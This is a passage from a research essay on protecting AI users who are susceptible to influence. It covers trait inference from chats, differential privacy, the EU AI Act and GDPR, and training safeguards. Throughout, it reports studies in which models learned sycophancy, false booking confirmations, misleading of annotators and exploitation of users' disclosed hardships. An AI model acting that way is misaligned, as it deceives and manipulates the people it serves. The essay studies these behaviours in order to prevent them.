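| Party preference | 41.6% | 19.9% |
| Age bracket | 40.8% | 14.9% |
| Income bracket | 9.0% | 8.3% |

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the volunteers were unlike the country as a whole. About 64% were of one gender, so always guessing that gender would have been right about 64% of the time. The model's accuracy in predicting income was close to chance. Chen and colleagues also found that socioeconomically vulnerable groups saw more gambling advertisements, but this does not establish that these groups respond more strongly to the same advertisement.

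Conversations about mental health can reveal more sensitive facts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (October 2026) reported results from 240 simulated conversations. They took the users' profiles from a national health survey in the United States and told the model playing each user to treat personal details as private. Another model read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. On average, it recovered 33% of a profile with one guess per attribute and 41% with three. Its first guess about past or present mental health conditions was correct in 92.5% of conversations.

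The figures for mental health are probably too high. The simulated users revealed how severe their depression was in 86% of conversations, while real people did so in 27% of the counselling transcripts that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Simulated users with serious distress exposed no more of their profiles than those with little distress, but the instructions described every simulated user as going through a difficult period, which may have hidden a difference.

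These three studies infer traits such as age, politics and distress, which may correlate with susceptibility, but none infers susceptibility itself. The closest attempt is *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), in which 84 people used chatbots that could estimate how willing a user was to disclose private information. Even this estimate is a guess from the conversation about one kind of readiness, not a measurement of how much the person changes in response to influence.

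Even an accurate inference about a trait can be a poor guide to susceptibility. Suppose that 2% of people are susceptible, and that 30% of them are in distress, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a model detected distress perfectly, only about 6% of the people it flagged would be susceptible. If it detected 80% of distressed people and wrongly flagged 10% of people not in distress, the share would fall to under 4%. The system would infer something intimate about many people but provide little information about how to protect them. Questionnaires and profiles have so far predicted susceptibility poorly, as discussed in an earlier section, so the loss of privacy is better established than the benefit.

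### What users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a tool that listed what a language model could infer from them. Each participant rated about a dozen inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool selected the other half because they seemed especially sensitive.

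Participants were more curious than distressed, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 if the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit their vulnerabilities, such as health conditions or trouble managing time. They trusted the platform more because they had chosen to deal with it.

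That trust may be misplaced when it comes to susceptibility, because a platform that trains on its users' ratings can also have an incentive to exploit them. Monteiro and colleagues also note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the context of a conversation, so users may not be able to separate the platform from the advertiser as clearly as the survey did.

The study did not cover estimates of susceptibility, but its results suggest how people might react to them. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, and higher for inferences they thought useful. A note that someone gives in easily could well strike that person as intrusive and surprising, and they might accept it only if it obviously protected them. The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, so the averages are a rough guide at best.

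Participants also wanted to correct wrong inferences. An inference about susceptibility is harder to correct than one about a job title, because people may not realise how easily they are influenced. If a user removes a flag that marks them as susceptible, the system can't determine whether the flag was wrong or the user still needs protection.

### What differential privacy can and cannot hide

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs O,

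P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

The number ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. When ε is zero, the output cannot depend on anyone's data. When it is 1, replacing one person's record with another can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely.

A common way to satisfy the inequality is to add random noise. Suppose a platform has measured how far each of 10,000 people shifted on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants to publish the average with ε at 1. One person can change the average by at most 0.0001, so noise with a typical size of 0.0001 is enough, and the published average is still accurate. If the platform applies the same method to one person's shift, that person can change the result by as much as 1, so the noise has a typical size of 1. The result is then useless for telling a shift of 0.8 from one of 0.01.

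No cleverer method can avoid this problem, because the inequality itself limits what anyone can learn about the individual. If 2% of people are susceptible and ε is 1, no output can raise the probability that a particular person is susceptible above

0.02e / (0.02e + 0.98) ≈ 5.3%

A test that found 95% of susceptible people would also have to flag at least 86% of ordinary ones. Raising the maximum chance that a flagged person is susceptible from 5.3% to 50% requires an ε of 3.9, at which one person's data can make an output 49 times as likely. A central estimate of one person's susceptibility therefore can't be both informative and strongly private.

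A weaker version, joint differential privacy, lets the output a person receives depend freely on their own data, while limiting what everyone else's outputs reveal about them. This would permit safeguards tailored to each person, but it protects people from other users, not from the platform that makes the calculation.

Differential privacy is better suited to learning population patterns. A model trained with it could learn that people who write about debt late at night tend to respond strongly to gambling offers, without revealing much about anyone in the training data. But a platform could apply that pattern to someone whose data it never used in training. Monteiro and colleagues therefore list differential privacy among the protections that cannot fully address the risks of inference.

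The noise also makes estimates about small groups less accurate than estimates about large ones. Suppose the platform knows which 20 of 1,000 users belong to a susceptible group and publishes each group's average shift with ε at 1. The typical error from the noise is 0.05 for the 20 and about 0.001 for the other 980. With a million users, the error for the same 2% would be only 0.00005, so a large enough platform can publish a single average with little error from the noise. Training a neural network is harder, because the usual method limits each example's effect on every update and adds noise to all of the model's parameters each time.

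Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups that were rare in the data or already hard to classify. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. Rare or unusual examples tend to produce large corrections to the model, and private training shrinks these the most because it limits how much each example can change the model.

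In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021), Tran, Dinh and Fioretto found that a group's losses also depend on other properties of its data, such as how close its members lie to the boundary between classes, and proposed a way to reduce the disparity. None of these experiments concerned susceptibility. But a highly susceptible 2% would be rare and unlike other users, so private training would probably make a population model worse at describing the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

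### Keeping the model on the user's device

A developer could train a private population model, download it to each person's phone and adapt it there to that person's history. The history and the estimate of their susceptibility would never leave the phone, so the company would have no list of susceptible people for a thief to steal from its servers or an advertiser to buy.

However, the estimate would still exist, close to the system that might exploit it. If the assistant on the phone also learns from this one user's ratings, it can use the same history to exploit them, without needing a cue to single them out. The company also writes the software and could change the estimate's purpose in the next update.

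Many assistants generate their replies on a server, so the messages must leave the phone anyway. If the phone adds an instruction to avoid gambling, the server can infer why. Other software on the device is also a risk. Chen and colleagues point out that browser extensions for ordinary tasks, such as finding coupons, often have permission to read whatever appears on the page. For some people, an abusive partner who has the phone's passcode may be a greater danger than a distant thief.

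Local models are also harder to check, because a developer who can't see individual estimates can't easily tell whether they are wrong for unusual people. The phones could send back noisy totals, but the noise would again obscure the smallest groups most.

### European law on profiling and vulnerability

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how developers make and keep susceptibility estimates. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including predictions about their preferences, behaviour, health or economic situation. An estimate of how easily someone changes their mind fits that definition, whether it is meant to protect them or to make a profit. The developer needs a legal basis for the estimate and may collect only the data that its purpose requires.

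Article 5 of the GDPR also forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. This is the part of the law that addresses the dilemma most directly, since a platform that collected data to protect people could not simply pass it to its advertising department. But the rule would not stop someone who stole the data, and an optimiser could break it without anyone at the company noticing.

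Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Susceptibility is not on the list, but an estimate based on depression or addiction would involve health data. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-184/20 that the stricter rules also apply to data that reveal such facts indirectly. A company would then need one of the exceptions in Article 9, most plausibly the person's explicit consent, which is a weak safeguard for people who agree to things unusually readily.

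Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A single advertisement rarely has such an effect, but under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on profiling, targeted advertising can have one, particularly if it uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

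The EU's AI Act regulates exploitation directly. Under Article 5(1)(b), much of which Oxford University Press (2024) quotes in a commentary on its blog, nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It exploits a vulnerability that a person or specific group has because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person or a member of that group.
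- The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

As an example of the exploitation the Act bans, the law firm Holla's *The AI Act explained* describes offering older people more expensive insurance because of their reduced cognitive abilities. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so it can apply to a policy that learned to exploit people in training, even if nobody intended it. But the harm must be significant, so an assistant that persuades pensioners to buy a slightly overpriced kettle probably doesn't violate the ban.

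The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. There is therefore little evidence of how regulators will interpret the conditions in practice. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

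### Susceptibility outside the listed grounds

On its plain wording, Article 5(1)(b) does not protect a healthy, well-paid man of forty who does almost anything a chatbot recommends, because his susceptibility does not come from his age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The drafting history supports this reading. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the European Parliament made the most amendments to the original proposal, and the most restrictive ones. Parliament's 2023 version would have covered "known or predicted personality traits", which describes a susceptibility estimate well, but the final text omits those words.

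The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* allow a temporary situation such as unemployment or heavy debt to count. They exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it.

Galli and Novelli argue that "specific social situation" should be read more widely, to include the interaction with the AI system itself. They object that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people, whereas everyone who deals with an AI system is vulnerable to some degree, depending on its design. The Act's recitals give this reading some support because they elsewhere link vulnerability to dependence, for example in people who rely on public benefits. A wide reading would also suit the ban's purpose if, as the Future of Privacy Forum concludes, that purpose is to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But if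 every conversation with an AI system counted as a specific social situation, the list of grounds would exclude almost nobody. A court would probably find that hard to reconcile with the word "specific" and with Parliament's unsuccessful amendment.

The man has better protection under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which applies to everyone. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that lied to him about an investment could break this rule. A platform that identified him as easily influenced and repeatedly showed him accurate gambling advertisements might not, because it would not deceive him. It might not break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities either, because his susceptibility does not stem from a listed ground.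 The GDPR would still restrict the profiling.

### The case for accepting some of the cost

Without information about individuals, a safeguard has to treat everyone alike, which can leave susceptible people with less protection. In the earlier example, the harm is 20 times as bad as the inconvenience, and 20 people in a thousand are susceptible. Caution with everyone prevents harm equivalent to 400 units of inconvenience but causes 980 units for the others, so a developer who weighs the two would not adopt it. Caution with only the people flagged by the crude estimate prevents harm equivalent to 380 units and causes 220. The estimate therefore makes it worthwhile to protect 19 people whom a uniform rule would have left exposed.

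For very serious harms the estimate matters less, because being cautious with everyone is worthwhile once the harm is more than 49 times as bad as the inconvenience. The case for using individual information is therefore strongest for advice that is useful to most people and dangerous to a few, such as a strict diet plan or a tip about a risky investment. In Kempermann and colleagues' evaluation, for example, the judge rated the same financial and health advice much less safe when told how vulnerable the user was. A safeguard without that information would have had no basis for changing the advice.

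This argument justifies using some individual information at the time of a decision, but not necessarily keeping it. If susceptibility rises and falls with distress, a flag set last spring may no longer describe the person, though a thief could still learn from it that they once had a crisis. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences useful only for a particular task to expire once the task was done. If susceptibility were a stable trait, a developer would have more reason to keep the estimate, but the estimate would also stay useful to a thief for longer.

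## Protecting susceptible users without profiling them

Even if a developer cannot or should not identify susceptible users, it can hide the cues from which the system would learn to single them out, judge a policy by its effects on the most affected users, or limit how the system treats everyone.

### Hiding the cues from training

A model can learn to single out gameable users only if something in its input predicts who will reward a harmful reply. If the developer deletes memory and profile data from the training conversations, the model has to treat users more alike, so the majority's disapproval of harmful replies protects a small gameable minority.

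Deleting the data does not address weaknesses that everyone shares. In the booking simulations, no user could see that the booking had failed, so a false confirmation pleased them all, and the model could learn to give one without a profile. A weakness shared by a large minority can also change how a model treats everyone. For example, hiding users' goals in training made a model more lenient toward all of them. Zhang and colleagues also compared six publicly released models trained for empathy with the models they were built from. Five of the six more often endorsed people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, and in one the rate rose from 30% to 64%. Each model differed from its predecessor in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

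Zhang and colleagues suggest auditing the mix of users in training and adding users who reward being challenged. Penalising endorsement directly was less reliable. When they penalised it for users who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement fell in one training run and rose in another.

Removing profiles from the training data also doesn't determine how the model will respond when it is given a profile later. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a matching profile made all 14 models more sycophantic, although the users were synthetic and had never rated anything. They suggest that an assistant may need to leave out the profile, or summarise it differently, when a question calls for correction. Doing this only for high-stakes questions would miss much of the problem, since the profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points at both medium and high stakes.

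How a system stores memories also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found that models were more sycophantic with them than when reading the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, so a developer might reduce sycophancy without discarding the history. The effect also varies between models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, possibly because it was bad at building them.

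### Ratings from people the model knows nothing about

A developer can also leave the profiles in place and have paid annotators rate the replies. A note in a profile that the user depends on the assistant then no longer predicts approval, because someone else gives the rating. However, Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who chat with the model themselves reveal information that it can use to exploit them.

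Annotators also share weaknesses, and models learned to mislead them in the study by Wen and colleagues. Annotators may be less inclined than users to reward undeserved agreement, but the evidence is mixed. The table shows how many percentage points more often people in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

| What the user's message contained | Users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
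|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| A contested moral or interpersonal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| A low-stakes claim | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| A high-stakes claim | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

The website's users favoured agreement most strongly where it was least deserved, and more strongly when the stakes were high. The crowdworkers showed a much weaker preference for agreement in those cases, but a stronger one than the users when the stakes were low. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of using annotators, because the datasets also differ in their requests, replies and instructions. For example, the crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests, which may have made them judge more like users.

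Annotators should probably not see how the user reacted to a reply. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ratings from a separate rater who saw the whole conversation still reflected much of the users' wish for validation. But an annotator who doesn't see the reaction can't tell whether the advice helped. Users' own ratings, which are free, contain some of that information.

### How cues return during a conversation

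A system without a profile can still learn about a user from the conversation. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that each message from a gameable user contains a weak sign that is 1.5 times as likely to come from them as from other users. After one message, the chance that the user is gameable is 3%. After ten independent messages it is 54%, which is high enough for targeting to earn more approval than disapproval on average, if the two count equally. If the system keeps no memory, the estimate returns to 2% at the start of each conversation.

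Language models can combine evidence in this way. In one task in *BayesBench* (2026), models learned about a simulated user from a sequence of film ratings, even when the researchers had obscured descriptions that could have given hints. Larger models identified the user's hidden type more accurately as ratings accumulated, but they still struggled to predict the user's ratings of new films. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover unstated preferences by talking with a user, though their success varied widely between tasks. Neither study tested for signs of susceptibility.

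An assistant with memory can rebuild a deleted profile. In a small pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts about a user and had stored more than 120 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. The prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes, and the pilot covered only two users, so the total is a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

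A developer could train only on short conversations, which give the model less time to identify susceptible users. However, the assistant would then have no training in the long conversations in which people may come to depend on it.

### Judging a policy by its worst-affected users

Hiding cues changes what the system can learn about individuals. A developer can instead change how much a badly affected individual counts. Let S be how far a policy shifts a person's preferences beyond natural preference shift. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of S over the worst-affected share α of users:

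CVaR_α(S) = min_β { β + E[max(S − β, 0)]/α }

The best β is the shift at which a person enters the worst-affected share. In the earlier example, 98% of users shift by 0.01 and 2% by 0.8, so the mean is 0.0258 and the policy passes a limit of 0.05. The worst-affected 5% consist of the whole susceptible minority and another 3% of users, so their average is

(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.01)/0.05 = 0.326

and the policy fails. The choice of α determines how small a group the limit can protect. With α at 5%, a minority of 0.25% could still shift by 0.8 without breaking the limit.

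The developer doesn't need to know which groups exist. No group that makes up at least a share α of users can have an average shift above CVaR_α, because that figure is already the highest average of any group of that size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a related guarantee to protect minorities that a model serves badly. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, considers many ways of giving some users more weight and trains the model against the worst of them. If a group makes up a share α_k of users, its average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss over all reweightings within a distance of

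r_k = (1/α_k − 1)²

from the original data. This distance is 16 for a group of 20% and 2,401 for a group of 2%. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it.

In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, because badly served users left and the next model had less data about them. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups, and in a separate test it kept accuracy at 75% for a minority of 1%. Hashimoto and colleagues also had crowdworkers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English with an autocomplete system, then used their survey answers to simulate who would keep using it. For the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for the majority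 dialect fell only slightly.

Badly served users in these experiments were dissatisfied, but gameable users approve of the replies that harm them. Applying a tail objective to ratings would therefore strengthen the incentive to manipulate them. In the opening example of a thousand people thinking of having a drink, an assistant that discourages everyone gets ten thumbs-down, all from gameable users. Encouraging only the gameable users to drink raises overall approval only from 99% to 100%, but it raises approval among the least satisfied 5% from 80% to 100%. A tail objective has to measure preference change or harm instead of approval.

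When a policy treats everyone alike, protecting the worst-affected users can leave the majority worse off. The slate in the earlier example adds 0.03 to the objective for each of the 98% and subtracts 1 for each of the susceptible 2%. It raises the mean, but the worst-affected 5% average −0.38, so a policy optimised for a tail objective would not show it. For each susceptible person this spares a loss of 1, 49 others together miss out on a gain of 1.47. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their approach to John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They acknowledge the objection that such principles are extremely risk-averse, but leave that debate to others.

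### Why the worst-affected are hard to measure

Nobody can directly observe how far a policy has shifted a person. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) analyses what can still be learned about the worst-affected share. In one example, people's outcomes follow the same bell curve with and without a policy, with a standard deviation of 1. If each person would have the same outcome either way, the policy harms nobody. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the policy leaves the worst-affected 10% about 2.5 points worse off on average. An experiment that observes only one outcome per person produces the same data in both cases.

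A developer can instead use predictions based on what is known about each person, but Kallus proves that even accurate average predictions for people with the same features may understate the harm to the worst-affected share, and never overstate it. If no feature separates the susceptible 2% from everyone else, the model predicts a shift of 0.0258 for every user. The predicted average for the worst-affected 5% is therefore also 0.0258, and the tail objective protects no better than the mean. If the developer also knew that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.11, another of Kallus's bounds would place the true average for the worst-affected 5% between 0.026 and 0.51, a range that includes both safe and very harmful policies.

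Features that partly identify susceptible people are more useful. If half of the susceptible minority belong to a recognisable 5% of users, that group's average shift is 0.168, which exceeds the limit but understates the true figure of 0.326 for the worst-affected 5%. If the predictions are accurate, a policy that exceeds the limit therefore harms some group, but a policy that stays within it may also be harmful. Looking within subgroups doesn't solve this. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that a treatment can benefit a subgroup on average while harming many of its members, even in the best case consistent with the data and mild assumptions.

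Noise causes the opposite error by making a harmless policy look harmful. The top 5% of a bell curve lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If a harmless policy shifts everyone by 0.01 and the measurements have a standard error of 0.2, the 5% of users with the largest measured shifts will average about 0.42. This is more than the 0.326 that an exact measurement would give for the harmful policy. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-noise data weaken their guarantee and that an adversary can create high-loss examples that resemble a minority.

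Discarding extreme cases may remove the people the objective is meant to protect. *DORO* (2021) leaves out the hardest training examples as likely outliers. If it left out the most affected 2% in the example, the remaining users would all have a shift of 0.01. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) offers efficient algorithms with error guarantees for data that contain outliers, but a single extreme value is not enough to tell whether a measurement is wrong or a person is unusual.

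Measuring the same people again can help distinguish a harmful policy from a harmless one. In the example, if the developer picks the 5% with the largest measured shifts and remeasures them, their average shift the second time is about 0.01 under the harmless policy and 0.32 under the harmful one. This works if the errors in the two measurements are independent, but a model that wrongly treats a susceptible person as ordinary will produce the same error both times. With real people, a second measurement may also require influencing them again.

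### Limits that apply to everyone

The remaining approach regulates what the system does, so it doesn't require estimating how much anyone's preferences shift. For example, a developer could forbid an assistant to use a hardship the user has disclosed to argue for or pressure them into taking an option it is promoting, deciding at once, or no longer asking others. This rule applies Jiang and colleagues' definition of exploitation. It covers every user, and a reviewer can check compliance by reading the user's message and the assistant's reply.

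The wording matters because the assistant may need to discuss the hardship, and the definition allows this, for example as a reason against the promoted option. A ban on mentioning money problems would have stopped GPT-5.4-mini from advising a customer who was short of money not to pay for seat selection. A rule that let the assistant cite money problems only in favour of the cheaper option would also fail, because it would have permitted the advice that the waiter stop his antibiotics early.

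A developer could draw more specific limits from Jiang and colleagues' data. They sorted exploitative sentences by tactic and found that about 70% of those exploiting distress promised emotional relief. Of those exploiting a lack of money, 72% to 77% presented the cost as a saving or an investment. When customers had nobody to talk to, the most common tactic was to present the assistant as someone they could rely on. The developer could forbid each of these tactics as sales pressure without deciding whether a particular customer is lonely or anxious.

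Some existing models don't significantly target vulnerable customers, so a model can follow an operator's instructions without doing so. But a rule that limits only wording is easy to evade. When Jiang and colleagues told the open models to hide the operator's goal, the extra exploitation of distressed customers disappeared, but the extra exploitation of customers short of money remained at 10.2 points. One reply looked like a balanced comparison of costs but ended by recommending financing that committed the customer to the operator's option. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals, so that hidden goals are easier to trace.

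The rule also does not cover harm that involves no disclosed hardship. For example, an assistant can agree with a former drinker's plan to have a drink without mentioning a weakness. A separate limit could forbid the assistant from encouraging a relapse, whoever the user is. But training on ratings can still teach a model harmful replies that no rule covers. In one case, a filter against false booking confirmations led the model to talk users out of booking.

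Limits on exposure are broader but also block more useful content. Under the toy rule with no return to baseline, one gambling advertisement raises a susceptible user's liking from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas ten raise an ordinary user's to only 0.52. A cap that protected the susceptible user would therefore have to be close to a ban. Most people would lose little from a ban on gambling advertisements, but a ban on strict diet plans would take useful advice from many. Users could also choose stricter limits for themselves, without anyone estimating their susceptibility, although the choice would itself be a cue that they are susceptible.

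### What each approach needs and costs

| Approach | What it must know about a person | What it can prevent | Cost to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing profiles and memory from training | Nothing beyond the conversation | Learned targeting that depends on stored cues | Less practice at useful personalisation, and possibly more flattery for everyone |
| Ratings from annotators | Nothing about the user's own approval | Learning which users reward harmful replies | Less information about whether advice helped |
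| Judging by the worst-affected share | An estimate of each test user's preference shift | Large shifts in any group above a chosen size | Some benefit, when protecting the minority requires changing the policy for everyone |
| Limits on manipulative techniques | Only what the user has disclosed in the conversation | The techniques named, whoever the user is | Little, if the rule still allows sympathy and protective advice |
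| Limits on content or exposure | Nothing | The harms named, even for unidentified users | Access to content that is safe for most people |

Losing personalisation can also make an assistant less safe. An assistant that no longer has access to information about a user's debts may recommend an investment that would be reasonable for somebody else. It therefore seems better to let the assistant use facts the user has chosen to share when it replies, but remove them from training on that user's ratings. The limit on exploiting hardship would then apply to how the assistant uses those facts.

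The tail objective is best suited to testing before release, on simulated users or volunteers, because the developer can compare estimated preference shifts without keeping a list of susceptible customers. Its results depend on whether the test includes people like those who will be harmed. If someone responds very strongly to accurate, ordinary recommendations and resembles nobody in the test, only a limit on that content for everyone would protect them.
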